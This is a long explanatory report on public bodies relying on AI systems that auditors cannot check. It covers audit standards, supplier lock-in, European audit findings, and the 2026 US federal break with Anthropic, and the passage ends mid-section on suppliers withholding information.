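# Public institutions that depend on AI they cannot audit, and the warnings of supreme audit institutions

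## What public auditors do and what they need from an AI system

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort applications, look for fraud, answer enquiries and help officials decide who receives a benefit. Private companies build and run many of these systems. A ministry may not know how a system it has bought reaches its results, and the independent auditors who examine public spending may have no way to find out. Some systems are also hard to give up once an institution has organised its staff and procedures around them. Public auditors in several countries have raised parts of this problem in their reports. How much weight their warnings deserve depends on what these auditors do and what their profession accepts as a check.

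### Supreme audit institutions

A supreme audit institution (SAI) is the independent national body that audits how a state raises and spends money, such as the Government Accountability Office in the United States. The statutes of the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI, 2022) define an SAI as the public body that exercises "the highest public auditing function" of a state or supranational organisation, independently and by virtue of law. Some countries have an office under an auditor general, while others have a court whose judges have authority over the officials who handle public funds. All SAIs are external auditors, meaning they are outside the bodies they examine, whereas an internal audit unit answers to the head of its own department.

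The basic principles of the profession come from INTOSAI's *The Lima Declaration* (1977). Under it, an SAI reports its findings at least once a year to parliament or another responsible public body, and the public can read the report. An SAI without the powers of a court usually cannot compel a ministry to change what it does. It publishes its findings, the audited body replies, and parliament can press for action. The government remains fully responsible for its actions and cannot use an audit as an excuse, so a favourable audit of an AI system does not shift responsibility for that system from the ministry to the auditor.

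In the same declaration, INTOSAI says that an SAI cannot do its work impartially or well unless it is independent of the bodies it audits and shielded from outside pressure. A minister who could dismiss the auditor, cut the audit budget or choose the topics could also soften the findings, leaving parliament with little more than the ministry's own account of itself. The declaration therefore calls for constitutional protection, a separate budget and audit staff who do not depend on the organisations they examine.

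INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007) turned these ideas into eight principles, and parts of two are directly relevant to AI bought from suppliers. SAIs should have "timely, unfettered, direct, and free access" to the documents and information they need. They should also have the power to audit the use of public money by any recipient, whatever its legal nature, so an SAI can at least argue for following a payment into a private company. However, SAIs normally audit how a government carries out a policy, not the policy itself. An auditor would therefore examine how well a ministry automates benefits, while ministers and parliament decide whether to automate them.

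Neither declaration is legally binding on states. INTOSAI acknowledged in 2007 that no SAI met all of the detailed provisions, and the UN General Assembly's *Promoting and fostering the efficiency, accountability, effectiveness and transparency of public administration* (2024) only encourages governments to apply the two texts in a manner consistent with their national institutions. Practice also seems to be getting worse. In a 2023 survey of 166 SAIs cited in the OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions*, 44 per cent reported timely, unconstrained and free access to the information they needed, down from 70 per cent in 2017. (A summary box in the same chapter gives 46 per cent.) These figures are self-reported and cover government records in general, not AI systems, but they suggest that many auditors already have trouble getting information before any supplier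 becomes involved.

Provincial and state audit offices do similar work below the national level. The Auditor General of Ontario audits the government of that Canadian province and reports to its legislature, and the Audit Office of New South Wales has the same role in the Australian state. Neither is an SAI, because the highest audit body in each country is a national office. The wider term "audit office" covers every public external auditor. A finding from Ontario has no national authority in Canada, but it may still interest other governments that buy from the same companies.

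### Financial, compliance and performance audits

INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) divides audits into three main types. An agency that uses AI to help decide benefit claims could face all three, and auditors may combine them in a single audit.

- A financial audit establishes whether an organisation's financial information is free from material misstatement, whether through fraud or error. The auditor would ask whether the agency's accounts give a true picture of what it paid out, including payments that rest on a faulty recommendation.
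- A compliance audit establishes whether activities follow the rules that govern them, such as laws, budget decisions and agreed terms. Here the auditor would ask whether the agency refused claims only on grounds that the benefits law allows.
- A performance audit examines economy, efficiency and effectiveness, and looks for the causes of any shortfall. The auditor would ask whether the system saves money, whether it shortens waiting times and whether claimants get correct decisions.

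Most of the AI audits that governments have published so far are performance or compliance audits. INTOSAI called for audits of computer systems, which it called "electronic data processing facilities", as early as 1977. Auditors were to examine planning, economical use, the prevention of misuse, the usefulness of the information produced, and whether the organisation had staff with the right expertise, preferably its own employees.

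### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

An audit report may contain only what "sufficient and appropriate" evidence supports. INTOSAI considers evidence sufficient when there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable, and appropriate when it is relevant, valid and reliable.

Suppose an agency has decided 40,000 claims with the help of an AI tool. One well-documented wrongful refusal is good evidence that the error can happen, but not sufficient evidence of how often. If auditors draw 300 claims at random, work through each by hand and find 12 wrong decisions, they can estimate the error rate at 4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 7 per cent. A supplier's statement that its product is 99 per cent accurate may summarise a very large test, but it is weak evidence because it comes from an interested party, the test cases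 may not resemble the agency's claimants, and the auditor cannot check it without the underlying data.

Auditors' usual methods of obtaining evidence include inspecting records, observing work, asking questions, seeking confirmation from outsiders, recalculating figures and reperformance, which means independently repeating a procedure. AI makes some of these methods harder to use than others. Auditors can still recalculate a result when a rule determines the right answer. They learn little from questioning officials who do not know how the system works. Reperformance requires the original inputs and the version of the system that was running at the time, and the agency may have kept neither.

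The standard allows two levels of assurance, and neither requires certainty. *Reasonable assurance* is high but not absolute, and auditors express it as a positive conclusion, for example that the payments complied with the law. With *limited assurance*, they report only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest non-compliance. An auditor therefore needs enough good evidence for the particular conclusion in the report, but does not need to understand every calculation inside a model.

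INTOSAI also prescribes what auditors should do when they cannot obtain that evidence. In an audit that ends in a formal opinion, the auditor qualifies the opinion if the gap is material (likely to influence the decisions of the report's users) but confined to certain items. If the gap is both material and pervasive, the auditor disclaims, which means giving no opinion. A performance audit usually has no such opinion, and the auditors instead describe the limits of what they could examine. Auditors may therefore report an AI system that nobody could check in a paragraph about scope rather than as a finding of fault.

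Auditors may use the work of other auditors or experts if they obtain evidence of those people's competence and independence and of the quality of their work. The SAI remains solely responsible for its report. A supplier may offer a third-party assurance report, in which an outside assessor describes the supplier's controls. Such a report can save work, but the auditor still has to judge the assessor and the scope of the assessment.

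The SAIs' standards for financial audits incorporate the International Standards on Auditing, whose rules on evidence are under revision. In August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board proposed a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment and stronger requirements for judging whether information is relevant and reliable (IAASB, 2026). The board preferred general principles to rules for particular technologies. The drafts are not in force, and the board is taking comments until December 15, 2026.

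### Auditability

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability, which are often confused with it. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. Explainability makes the system's workings understandable to people. Auditability is the capacity of a system, together with the processes around it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against standards set in advance. The paper argues that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, though both make an audit easier. Auditability depends on things such as documentation, traceable data and access to logs, which automatically record what the system received and produced. It also depends on the contract, because a log is no use to an auditor if the supplier may lawfully withhold it.

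### One benefits decision and the organisations behind it

The evidence about a public AI system is often spread across a supply chain. The public body decides the case and answers for the decision. A supplier sells the software that officials use, which may rely on a general-purpose model (an AI model usable for many tasks) that a different company trained. A cloud host runs the software and stores the data on its own computers. One company may fill several of these roles, and some public bodies build their own products.

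The following case is invented. A woman applies for an allowance that the law reserves for people who earn less than 1,200 euros a month, not counting back pay for earlier periods. She earns 1,050 euros a month and uploads three payslips, one of which includes 900 euros of back pay. The supplier's product extracts the text, adds the eligibility rules and a set of written instructions, and sends everything to a general-purpose model on the cloud host's machines. The model's output averages all the sums, including the back pay, to get an income of 1,350 euros a month, and recommends refusal. A caseworker with many files to finish accepts the recommendation, and the agency sends a refusal letter. A year later, an auditor selects her file as part of a sample.

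| Organisation | Evidence it might hold | What the auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Public body | Application, payslips, recommendation, caseworker's notes, letter, appeals, contract, tests before purchase | Whether the refusal was lawful and whether anyone challenged the recommendation |
| Product supplier | Instructions to the model, settings, logs, test results, dates of updates | Where the error arose and which other claims it affected |
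| Model maker | Evaluation results, records of training, version history | Whether the maker knew of the weakness and whether a new version introduced it |
| Cloud host | Access logs, records of what ran and when, security incidents | Who could see or change the data and whether the system ran as the supplier describes |

The auditor can show that the refusal was wrong from the agency's own file, without looking inside the model. The auditor leaves out the back pay, gets 1,050 euros and compares that with the legal limit. The same file may also be enough to find similar cases, if the agency stored each recommendation with the payslips behind it.

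Finding the cause is harder. The supplier's instructions may have omitted the rule on back pay, or they may have included it and the model's output may not have followed it. The auditor could tell which happened from the supplier's logs. If the refusals began the week the model maker changed versions, the model maker holds part of the evidence, and it may have no contract with the agency. The auditor's rights tend to be weaker over companies further removed from the agency, although the details differ between countries and contracts.

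The traditional model of an audit has no obvious place for these companies. INTOSAI describes at least three parties to every public audit: the auditor, the responsible party and the intended users of the report. In the invented case, the agency is the responsible party and parliament is the main user. According to Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, accountability requires that someone can give the reasons for a decision and that someone else is entitled to ask for them. If the public can question the official but not the developer whose choices shaped the outcome, it gets an answer that does not explain the decision. The caseworker can truthfully say that she followed the recommendation, but the claimant still does not know why she lost her allowance.

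### The concern as an argument

The worry about AI that public institutions depend on and cannot audit has three premises:

1. **Reliance.** A public body relies on an AI system to carry out a public function.
2. **Dependence.** The body cannot stop using the system, or replace it, without serious loss of service, cost or delay.
3. **Lack of verification.** Neither the body nor an independent auditor can verify the claims that justify using the system, for example that it is accurate, lawful and secure.

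If all three hold, a public function depends on claims that nobody answerable to the public can check, and the body cannot simply stop when doubts arise.

No premise is enough on its own. A tool that drafts summaries of internal meetings may be entirely opaque, and its errors can do harm before anyone notices them, but the office pays by the month and could return to written minutes the next day. A national pension calculator is much harder to give up, because millions of people would go unpaid if it stopped and replacing it could take years. But if the state holds the program code, the rules and complete records, an auditor can recalculate any pension, find a fault and have the agency correct it while payments continue. An agency may also have tied itself to an opaque system for five years without relying on it, if it uses the system only in a trial that has no effect on decisions. That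 may waste money, but it does not affect what happens to claimants.

Loi and Spielkamp describe two conditions similar to dependence and lack of verification. In "induced acceptance", people go along with automation that serves someone else's goals because avoiding it would be too burdensome. In "acceptance through ignorance", they use a system whose capabilities and methods they do not understand. Both conditions concern the person using the system. Auditors matter because the public can get an account of what government does in two ways, by looking for itself or by having auditors look on its behalf, and only the second is possible when a system is closed to the public.

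One objection is that governments have always relied on judgements they could not fully inspect, including those of their own officials. Loi and Spielkamp largely accept this, and write that the accountability problems they describe are not necessarily distinctive to AI. This narrows the concern but does not remove it. Opacity inside a model matters less where auditors can compare its results with a known right answer, as with the payslips, than where they have no such answer, as with a score that predicts fraud by people whom nobody then investigates.

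Without some form of verification, an auditor has no sound basis for reporting that an AI system works well, even if good results would be enough to make an unverifiable system acceptable. Loi and Spielkamp argue that accountability also has value apart from good results, since on one theory of democracy it is an essential part of self-government. The auditor's need for verification does not depend on that theory.

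All three premises can be true to different degrees, and audit offices seldom assert them together. A report that a ministry has only one possible supplier is evidence of dependence, and a report that an agency kept no test results is evidence of inadequate verification. Neither report establishes the whole argument unless the other premises also hold for the same system.

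## How public bodies come to depend on outside AI suppliers

Public bodies usually become tied to one supplier without intending to, through a series of smaller decisions that mostly made sense at the time. After some years, they find that leaving would cost more than staying, which economists call lock-in. This can happen with any purchased system, and much of the audit evidence concerns cloud services and government computing in general, with AI a recent addition.

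### From pilot to renewal

The agency in the earlier example, which decides claims for an income-tested allowance, starts with a pilot in which ten caseworkers try an AI product on old claims for three months. A pilot is cheap and easy to cancel, and suppliers sometimes lower the price further. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, offered its service to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) took the offer and gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. At that price, a department has little financial reason to compare products or to write down how it would stop using the one it has.

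After the pilot, the agency connects the product to its case files, eligibility rules and payment system. Engineers build these connections to the supplier's specifications and adjust the written instructions for one particular model until it gives usable results. The agency would have to redo much of this work to switch to another product. Useful records also accumulate on the supplier's computers, such as caseworkers' corrections to the tool's recommendations.

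The agency then reorganises its work. Managers cut the target time for a claim from 40 minutes to 15, drop an earlier manual check and promise the finance ministry savings. After that, a week without the tool creates a backlog and delays payments to claimants.

Staff who could do the task without the supplier's system gradually leave. Experienced caseworkers retire, and their successors have learned to review recommendations but have had little practice working out an income from payslips. The engineer who set up the system's connections takes a better-paid job, perhaps with the supplier. The agency can hire and train replacements, but not in the few weeks a sudden interruption would allow.

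By the time the contract comes up for renewal, staying is cheaper than switching. Suppose the agency pays 2 million euros a year and a rival offers a comparable product for 1.6 million. Switching would involve a one-off cost of 3 million euros for converting data, rebuilding connections, testing, retraining and temporarily running both systems side by side. The rival's lower price would save only 1.6 million over a four-year contract, so the agency renews. The supplier can also calculate that the switching cost, spread over four years, is 750,000 euros a year. It could therefore charge almost 2.35 million a year and still be cheaper than switching.

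An agency can stop at any of these steps. The US Office of Personnel Management was still trying out Claude in a test environment when the federal government broke with Anthropic in early 2026. A spokeswoman said that stopping its use of Claude should not affect the office's functions, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*.

### AI inside software the body already has

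A public body can also come to depend on AI without running a pilot. The company behind its office suite or case-management system can add a drafting assistant or a risk score in a routine update, and staff start to use the feature because it is on their screens. Since nobody has run a tender for the feature, nobody has asked the usual questions about accuracy, records or leaving the supplier. The feature also shares a contract with software that the body cannot easily drop.

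A public body may also get access to a model through several companies. The US Department of Veterans Affairs used a tool from a firm called Andesite AI to review possible cyber incidents. FedScoop found in the department's published list of AI uses that the tool drew on Claude through Amazon's cloud service. The department had recorded the whole chain, but the Treasury's list did not mention Claude at all, although about 100 of its engineers were writing code with Anthropic's products. FedScoop found Claude or Anthropic in roughly half of the 2025 lists from 20 agencies. It called this almost certainly an undercount, because the lists leave out national security, the Department of Defense and most research, and some entries do not name the model.

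If a public body does not know that it uses a model, it cannot plan how to stop using it. When an auditor asks for a list of its AI suppliers, the body will answer in good faith but leave some out.

### The EUROSAI parallel audit

The widest comparison by public auditors is the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) from EUROSAI, the European organisation of supreme audit institutions (SAIs). In a parallel audit, several institutions examine the same questions in their own countries and then combine the results. The SAIs of Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland took part, and Israel's coordinated the audit. They worked from May 2024 to December 2025 and published the joint report on 11 March 2026.

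The 12 institutions chose nine topics by vote: national strategy, budgets, regulatory guidelines, infrastructure, digital maturity, information security, government projects, human capital and language technology. According to EUROSAI, they wrote more than 92 questions on these topics, which called for yes-or-no, numerical or free-text answers. The coordinators grouped the free-text answers under common terms. Some participants did not get answers to every question. EUROSAI published percentages, and the counts below are calculated from those percentages and the number of answers.

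| Finding | Countries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government uses third-party providers for cloud or computing | 11 of 11 | 100% |
| A national cloud infrastructure exists | 7 of 11 | 64% |
| Shortage of AI experts in industry | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Shortage of AI researchers in universities | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Outside provider develops the language technology | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| Government and outside provider develop it together | 3 of 9 | 33% |
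| Government develops it alone | 1 of 9 | 11% |
| Developers must carry out bias audits before deployment | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| Mandatory cybersecurity protocols and training for AI staff | 3 of 10 | 30% |

So few countries replied that one country's answer changes a result by 9 to 11 percentage points. The figures describe those countries and are not a reliable basis for estimating results for Europe as a whole. The audit also examined how prepared governments were. Its joint chapters describe what governments have in place, and the auditors did not test whether particular AI systems gave correct results.

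The finding on cloud services is unanimous, but it does not show how much governments rely on outside companies. The question was only whether a government used third parties at all, so one that hosts a single experiment with an outside company counts the same as one that keeps all its AI there. Another question covered how many AI projects rely on outside providers, but the infrastructure chapter gives no figures for it. All seven countries with a national cloud also use outside companies, so a national cloud evidently does not remove the need for them. EUROSAI recommended that governments monitor "supplier concentration risks" in these mixed arrangements, along with their cost and resilience, but it did not report that any country had already lost control of a service.

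The question on experts was about industry, but EUROSAI's summary says more broadly that every country reported a shortage of experts. Ministries trying to hire them have to compete with companies that usually pay more, and only three of nine countries mentioned recruitment, retention or better conditions for specialists among their ways of closing the skills gap. EUROSAI warned that weak retention could deepen reliance on external providers, which matches the fourth step above, but it did not measure this effect.

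Language technology, software that processes or generates text and speech, matters a great deal to administrations that work in Latvian or Macedonian. Eight of the nine countries that answered develop it with outside help. EUROSAI considered that a small country may get better value from translation tools than from paying for its own model, but noted that translation can miss legal nuance and leave the government with less control of its data. Where suppliers play a central role, EUROSAI wanted governments to settle who maintains, updates, monitors and documents the model before expanding its use.

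A bias audit tests whether a system treats groups of people differently without good reason. The report's page on such audits gives the number of answers as both eight and nine, but only nine fits the printed 22 per cent. By contrast, 75 per cent of countries had guidelines on bias, discrimination or privacy. The timing of these checks affects dependence, because an agency can drop a system if it finds a fault during the pilot, but three years later it has to weigh the fault against the cost of switching.

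Public bodies face a similar gap when they decide whether to renew AI contracts. Seven of nine countries reported that AI had raised productivity, but only 44 per cent (consistent with four of nine) said they had a way to monitor and evaluate the results of AI projects. If the same nine countries answered both questions, at least three reported gains without having a way to evaluate them.

Estonia's National Audit Office surveyed 58 public organisations and received 48 replies, which described about 30 AI solutions. Most were still being tested and did not yet bring significant savings, better services or faster decisions. Many Estonian bodies could therefore still leave their suppliers easily. But the auditors also found that organisations lacked a "smart customer" for AI, meaning someone on the buyer's side who knows enough to say what is needed and judge what is delivered.

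### The Dutch cloud audit

A cloud service is computing or storage that a customer rents over the internet, and most AI products run on one. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Dark clouds are looming* (2025) describes how the central government came to use these services. It gives unusually firm numbers on how a state can come to depend on suppliers without deciding to, although it was not an audit of AI.

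The court asked every ministry for an overview of its cloud use, interviewed staff and outside experts, and examined three large contracts. The ministries reported 1,588 cloud services but did not know whether 26 per cent of them were public (shared with other customers), private or a mixture. The court also looked at 126 public cloud services that mattered most to the government's main tasks. For 84 of these, or 67 per cent, nobody had made the risk assessment that the government's rules required. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supplied more than half of the important public cloud services.

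The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that data might be poorly protected and that services could fail without notice. Dutch News' *Auditor criticises gov't for not assessing cloud service risks* (2025) reports that a spokesman for the court also warned that foreign governments, above all the American one, might gain access to Dutch information or even alter it. The auditors were describing what could happen because ministries had not assessed the risks, and they did not report that a foreign government had done either.

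The court's main recommendation was that the central government deal with the large cloud companies as a "single, unified organisation", because each ministry had its own policy and bargained from a weaker position. The state secretary for digitalisation agreed that the situation was concerning and that he had to improve his own supervision.

In March 2025 a majority of Dutch MPs backed a motion by Barbara Kathmann of the opposition GroenLinks-PvdA to stop using American cloud services (Dutch News, 2025). During the debate, MPs urged the government to stop moving confidential information to those services and to develop its own cloud. In an interview in the Netherlands Court of Audit's annual report, *Verslag van werkzaamheden 2025* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026), Kathmann said that ministries had once treated the cloud like an order for a box of pens. She said their thinking had since changed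 drastically, but the official cloud policy had not.

The Dutch tax administration decided to move much of its digital workplace to Microsoft's cloud despite the criticism. The state secretary responsible told parliament that no European alternative met the technical, legal and functional requirements, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch government criticised over reliance on Microsoft cloud*. This may well be true, but an organisation locked in to a supplier also tends to reach this conclusion, because it writes its requirements around the way it already works. The president of the Court of Audit wrote in the same annual report that dependence on American cloud services had forced the court to revise its own IT policy in 2025.

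### French findings on digital sovereignty

In France the debate is about digital sovereignty, roughly the state's ability to keep control of the systems and data it relies on. The Cour des comptes, the country's SAI, published *Les enjeux de souveraineté des systèmes d'information civils de l'État* on 31 October 2025. The report's first chapter is about France's unfulfilled ambition to achieve this sovereignty. When the auditors appeared before a committee of inquiry of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the rapporteur quoted their judgement that France was struggling to achieve the sovereignty it had announced.

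*Souveraineté* (2025), a hostile but useful summary by AASSDN, an association of former members of the French intelligence services, lists the main criticisms: ministries under-used the shared clouds the state had built for them, the administration relied on large American companies, each ministry went its own way, and there was no coherent strategy. If ministries buy cloud services elsewhere, the state pays for those as well as for its own cloud.

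In June 2026, the Cour des comptes published a report on the CNIL, the French data protection authority. Part of it covers the Health Data Hub, a public platform meant to give researchers faster access to health data, including data for training and testing medical AI. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the auditors found that researchers sometimes wait more than two years between applying for data and receiving it. An application goes to an ethics committee, then to the CNIL and finally to the national health insurance fund, which releases the data. The CNIL took an average of 63 days to examine an authorisation request in 2024, so its review cannot account for most of a two-year wait.

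According to the summary, repeated controversy over the choice of Microsoft to host the Health Data Hub's data delayed the platform's launch. This problem arose before the service had properly started, whereas lock-in usually means that a body cannot leave a supplier it has come to distrust. The case is weak evidence of the harm caused by dependence alone, because the long approval procedure would have slowed researchers with any host.

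French members of parliament have also held an inquiry into dependence on foreign technology, and its report was registered in July 2026 (Chatelain, 2026, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles*). One witness was Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. After the United States placed him under sanctions in August 2025, he lost many digital services and all card payments overnight, according to Theatrum Belli, a French defence publication. Although his case involved personal accounts and not AI, it led the court to begin moving to OpenDesk, a German suite of open-source office software.

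### The US federal break with Anthropic

Governments rarely replace an AI supplier at short notice, so a 2026 case from the United States is valuable evidence. The Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply chain risk. A political and contractual dispute caused the break, and no auditor had found fault with the model.

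The difficulty of the switch depended largely on how far each agency had built Claude into its work. The Treasury's engineers used it as a coding assistant, and a spokesman told FedScoop that "migration to alternatives has proceeded easily" to products from OpenAI and Google. The State Department had designed StateChat, an internal chatbot with thousands of users, to work with several models, and a source there said the ban vindicated that choice. But the quick substitute may not have been as good. A department memo said StateChat would use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now", according to The Hans India's *US Agencies Drop Anthropic, Shift AI Systems to OpenAI*, and The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* described that model as outdated.

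It was less clear how other agencies would replace Claude. NASA had one chatbot in a pilot and another planned, both based on Claude, and it was uncertain whether either had another model ready. HHS switched off Claude for its staff at once, and only then asked the technology chiefs of its divisions which other systems relied on Anthropic and what could replace them.

The Department of Defense had the most trouble moving off Claude, which was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that analysts use to sort satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. Hegseth's deadline expired at the end of August, but on 11 September Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department's fast-tracked migration was still under way. In October, an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Claude. According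 to the BBC article, carried in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, people familiar with the matter said that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran.

Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay shows such systems are not "plug and play". That is a reasonable reading, but the department has not explained why it missed the deadline. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, the war with Iran began the day after Hegseth set the deadline, and commanders may have been unwilling to change tools during the war. In Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Palantir's chief technology officer says that the change did not disrupt operations and that the department now uses models from xAI,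 OpenAI and Google, as well as models that it can run itself. He sells the platform, partly on the promise that customers can swap models. Both accounts may still be right, because taking more than seven months to switch could have helped the department avoid disruption.

The break was never uniform across the government. A federal judge in California halted the measures in March while the case went on, and the Federal Communications Commission signed new orders for Claude in May and July (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). On 27 August the judge ruled that the broad measures were unlawful, but accepted that the department was free to choose its AI supplier (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). An appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation by two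 votes to one on 25 September (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). A group of former US officials has asked that court to reconsider (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). So agencies had to plan for a switch without knowing whether the courts would uphold the order requiring it.

A second interruption came with no transition period for customers. In June, the US government placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. An agency that had met all its contract obligations could still have lost the model overnight because of a dispute it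 had no part in.

### How far this is ordinary software dependence

This dependence is arguably not specific to AI. Governments have been stuck with old payroll systems and databases for decades, for much the same reasons: data in awkward formats, connections to other systems, trained staff and contract terms. The Dutch audit and the French report on sovereignty describe dependence on computing suppliers that would exist without any AI, and the same calculation applies when renewing a contract for accounting software.

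A general-purpose model can be easier to replace than older software because it takes in and produces ordinary text, and several companies sell models that do similar work. The Treasury's engineers changed coding assistants quickly for these reasons, and few government databases could be moved as fast.

AI differs from other software mainly in how hard it is to show that a replacement works. An agency that changes its payroll program can run the old and new versions on last month's data and expect every salary to match. Two language models may give different recommendations on the same claim, and instructions tuned for one may work badly with the other. To tell whether the new model is better or worse, the agency needs a set of past cases with known correct answers. If it never tested the old model properly, it has no baseline for the comparison. Poor verification therefore makes an agency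 more dependent on its current supplier.

A public body also has less control over a hosted AI model than over software installed on its own machines, which usually keeps working after a dispute with the seller. The model's owner can change it, retire it or cut off access, as happened in June 2026. Other cloud software has the same weakness, but a new version of an AI model may also alter thousands of recommendations while the screens look the same.

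AI tools also differ from payroll software in the skills they put at risk. Staff can relearn the arithmetic that payroll software took over, or check it with a calculator. AI tools take over reading, summarising and some judgement, which staff need to practise if they are to notice a bad recommendation. How quickly people lose these skills is uncertain, and probably depends on how much of the work they still do themselves.

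### Remedies and what they cost

An *exit plan* is a prepared and costed way to move a service off a supplier's system. It lists where the body uses the model, including inside other products, along with a substitute, who would do the work and how long it would take. It should also include a rehearsal, because an untried plan may rely on an export function that does not work. Staff time is the main expense, and the plan needs revision whenever the system changes. Suppose this preparation costs the invented agency 200,000 euros and cuts the cost of moving from 3 million to 1 million. Switching to the rival now costs 1.2 million in all and saves 1.6 million over four years. Even if the agency stays, the plan limits what the supplier can charge, because above about 1.85 million a year the agency would have a reason to leave.

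*Portable data* means that a public body can take its records away in a form that other products can read. For an AI system, these records include the case files, written instructions, test cases, logs and staff corrections. The body has to negotiate portability before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier, and it may pay more for it. The same clauses can help auditors, who need many of these records. Moving the data does not reproduce the old model's behaviour, so the body still has to test the new model.

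Using several suppliers kept StateChat running. It also duplicates work, since each model needs its own security review, tests and adjustments, and a body that divides its spending may get smaller discounts. Two models can also share a weakness if they run on the same company's cloud. The Dutch recommendation partly conflicts with this approach. A government that buys as one organisation has more bargaining power, but if it gives all its business to one company, it has more to lose when that company fails or leaves.

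*In-house staff* can be useful without building models. A few people who can write requirements, test products and question a supplier's claims would make an agency the smart customer that Estonia's auditors found missing. Salaries are the obvious difficulty, and every country that answered EUROSAI's question reported a shortage of experts. Representatives of the French state's digital directorate, which runs shared services such as the network between ministries, told the Assemblée nationale that it has 250 staff and a budget of about 55 million euros. That budget covers far more than AI, but it gives an idea of what lasting central capacity costs a large country. An agency can preserve older skills more cheaply by having caseworkers decide a random share of claims without the tool. This slows some claims down, but it also lets the agency continually compare human and assisted decisions.

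With *publicly controlled systems*, the state acts as its own supplier. The French tax authority runs its own cloud, Nubo, and the gendarmerie has built its systems on free software, as members of parliament noted in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 39* (2026). The state then pays for development, security and repairs, and small countries have fewer users to spread those costs over. State-owned systems can also be under-used, as the French clouds are. *Clouds Over the Netherlands* (2025), a study of an internet governance organisation that moved to Amazon's cloud, argues that real change requires more than replacing foreign technology with a local equivalent. A badly managed domestic supplier can be as hard to leave as a foreign one.

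*Open-weight models* reduce a public body's dependence on a supplier without ending it. A company publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and the body can then run the model on computers of its choice. No company can switch off a copy the body already holds, although the licence may limit how the body uses it. The body decides when to change versions, and if it keeps the old version with the inputs and settings, an auditor can rerun a disputed case years later. But it has to pay for powerful hardware and for people who can secure and maintain the system, and the best open-weight model for its task may be weaker than a closed one. It still depends on someone to release better versions. The audit offices of India and Bulgaria have also turned to models of their own.

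## What can stop an auditor from checking an AI system

Five things can stop an auditor from finding out why the agency in the invented case refused an allowance. The agency may have no record of the system or of what it did, and the supplier may be legally free to withhold information. It may be impossible to say why the model produced its output. The system may have changed since the last test, or the audit office may have nobody able to do the work.

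Governments can deal with missing records, withheld information and staff shortages through laws, contracts and budgets. Tracing a model's output to understandable reasons is an unsolved scientific problem, and more money would at best speed up the research. A system that changes after testing poses both kinds of problem, because a contract can require notice of a new version, but somebody still has to find out how that version behaves.

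### Missing records

Auditors can't choose to examine an AI system they don't know about. An auditor who planned work from the US Treasury's list of AI uses would have had no reason to ask about Claude, which the list left out.

Even when the auditor knows about the system, there may be no record of what it did. If the invented agency kept only the refusal letter, the auditor could ask the woman for her payslips again and show that she qualified. But the auditor could not tell whether the tool had recommended refusal or the caseworker had overruled its recommendation to pay. Nor could the auditor search for other claimants with the same problem. Verma and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to poor logging and partly to developers who regard documentation as slow and optional in a fast-moving industry. They add that record-keeping requirements for AI are less clear and less strictly enforced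 than those in sectors such as healthcare.

Keeping records takes storage and staff time, and a law or contract can require it. However, such a requirement only helps with future decisions, because an agency cannot recreate a log it never kept, even with more money.

### Suppliers that withhold information

Courts in the United States use a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret, and according to Verma and colleagues, outsiders can see little more than the questionnaire. In 2016 ProPublica obtained scores through a public records request and compared them with whether the defendants later reoffended. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe disputed that the tool was biased.

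*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) attributes much of this kind of dispute to limited access. That explanation is only partly convincing. Access could have settled the factual questions, such as how the tool weighted each answer, but it would not have reconciled the two sides' different definitions of fairness.

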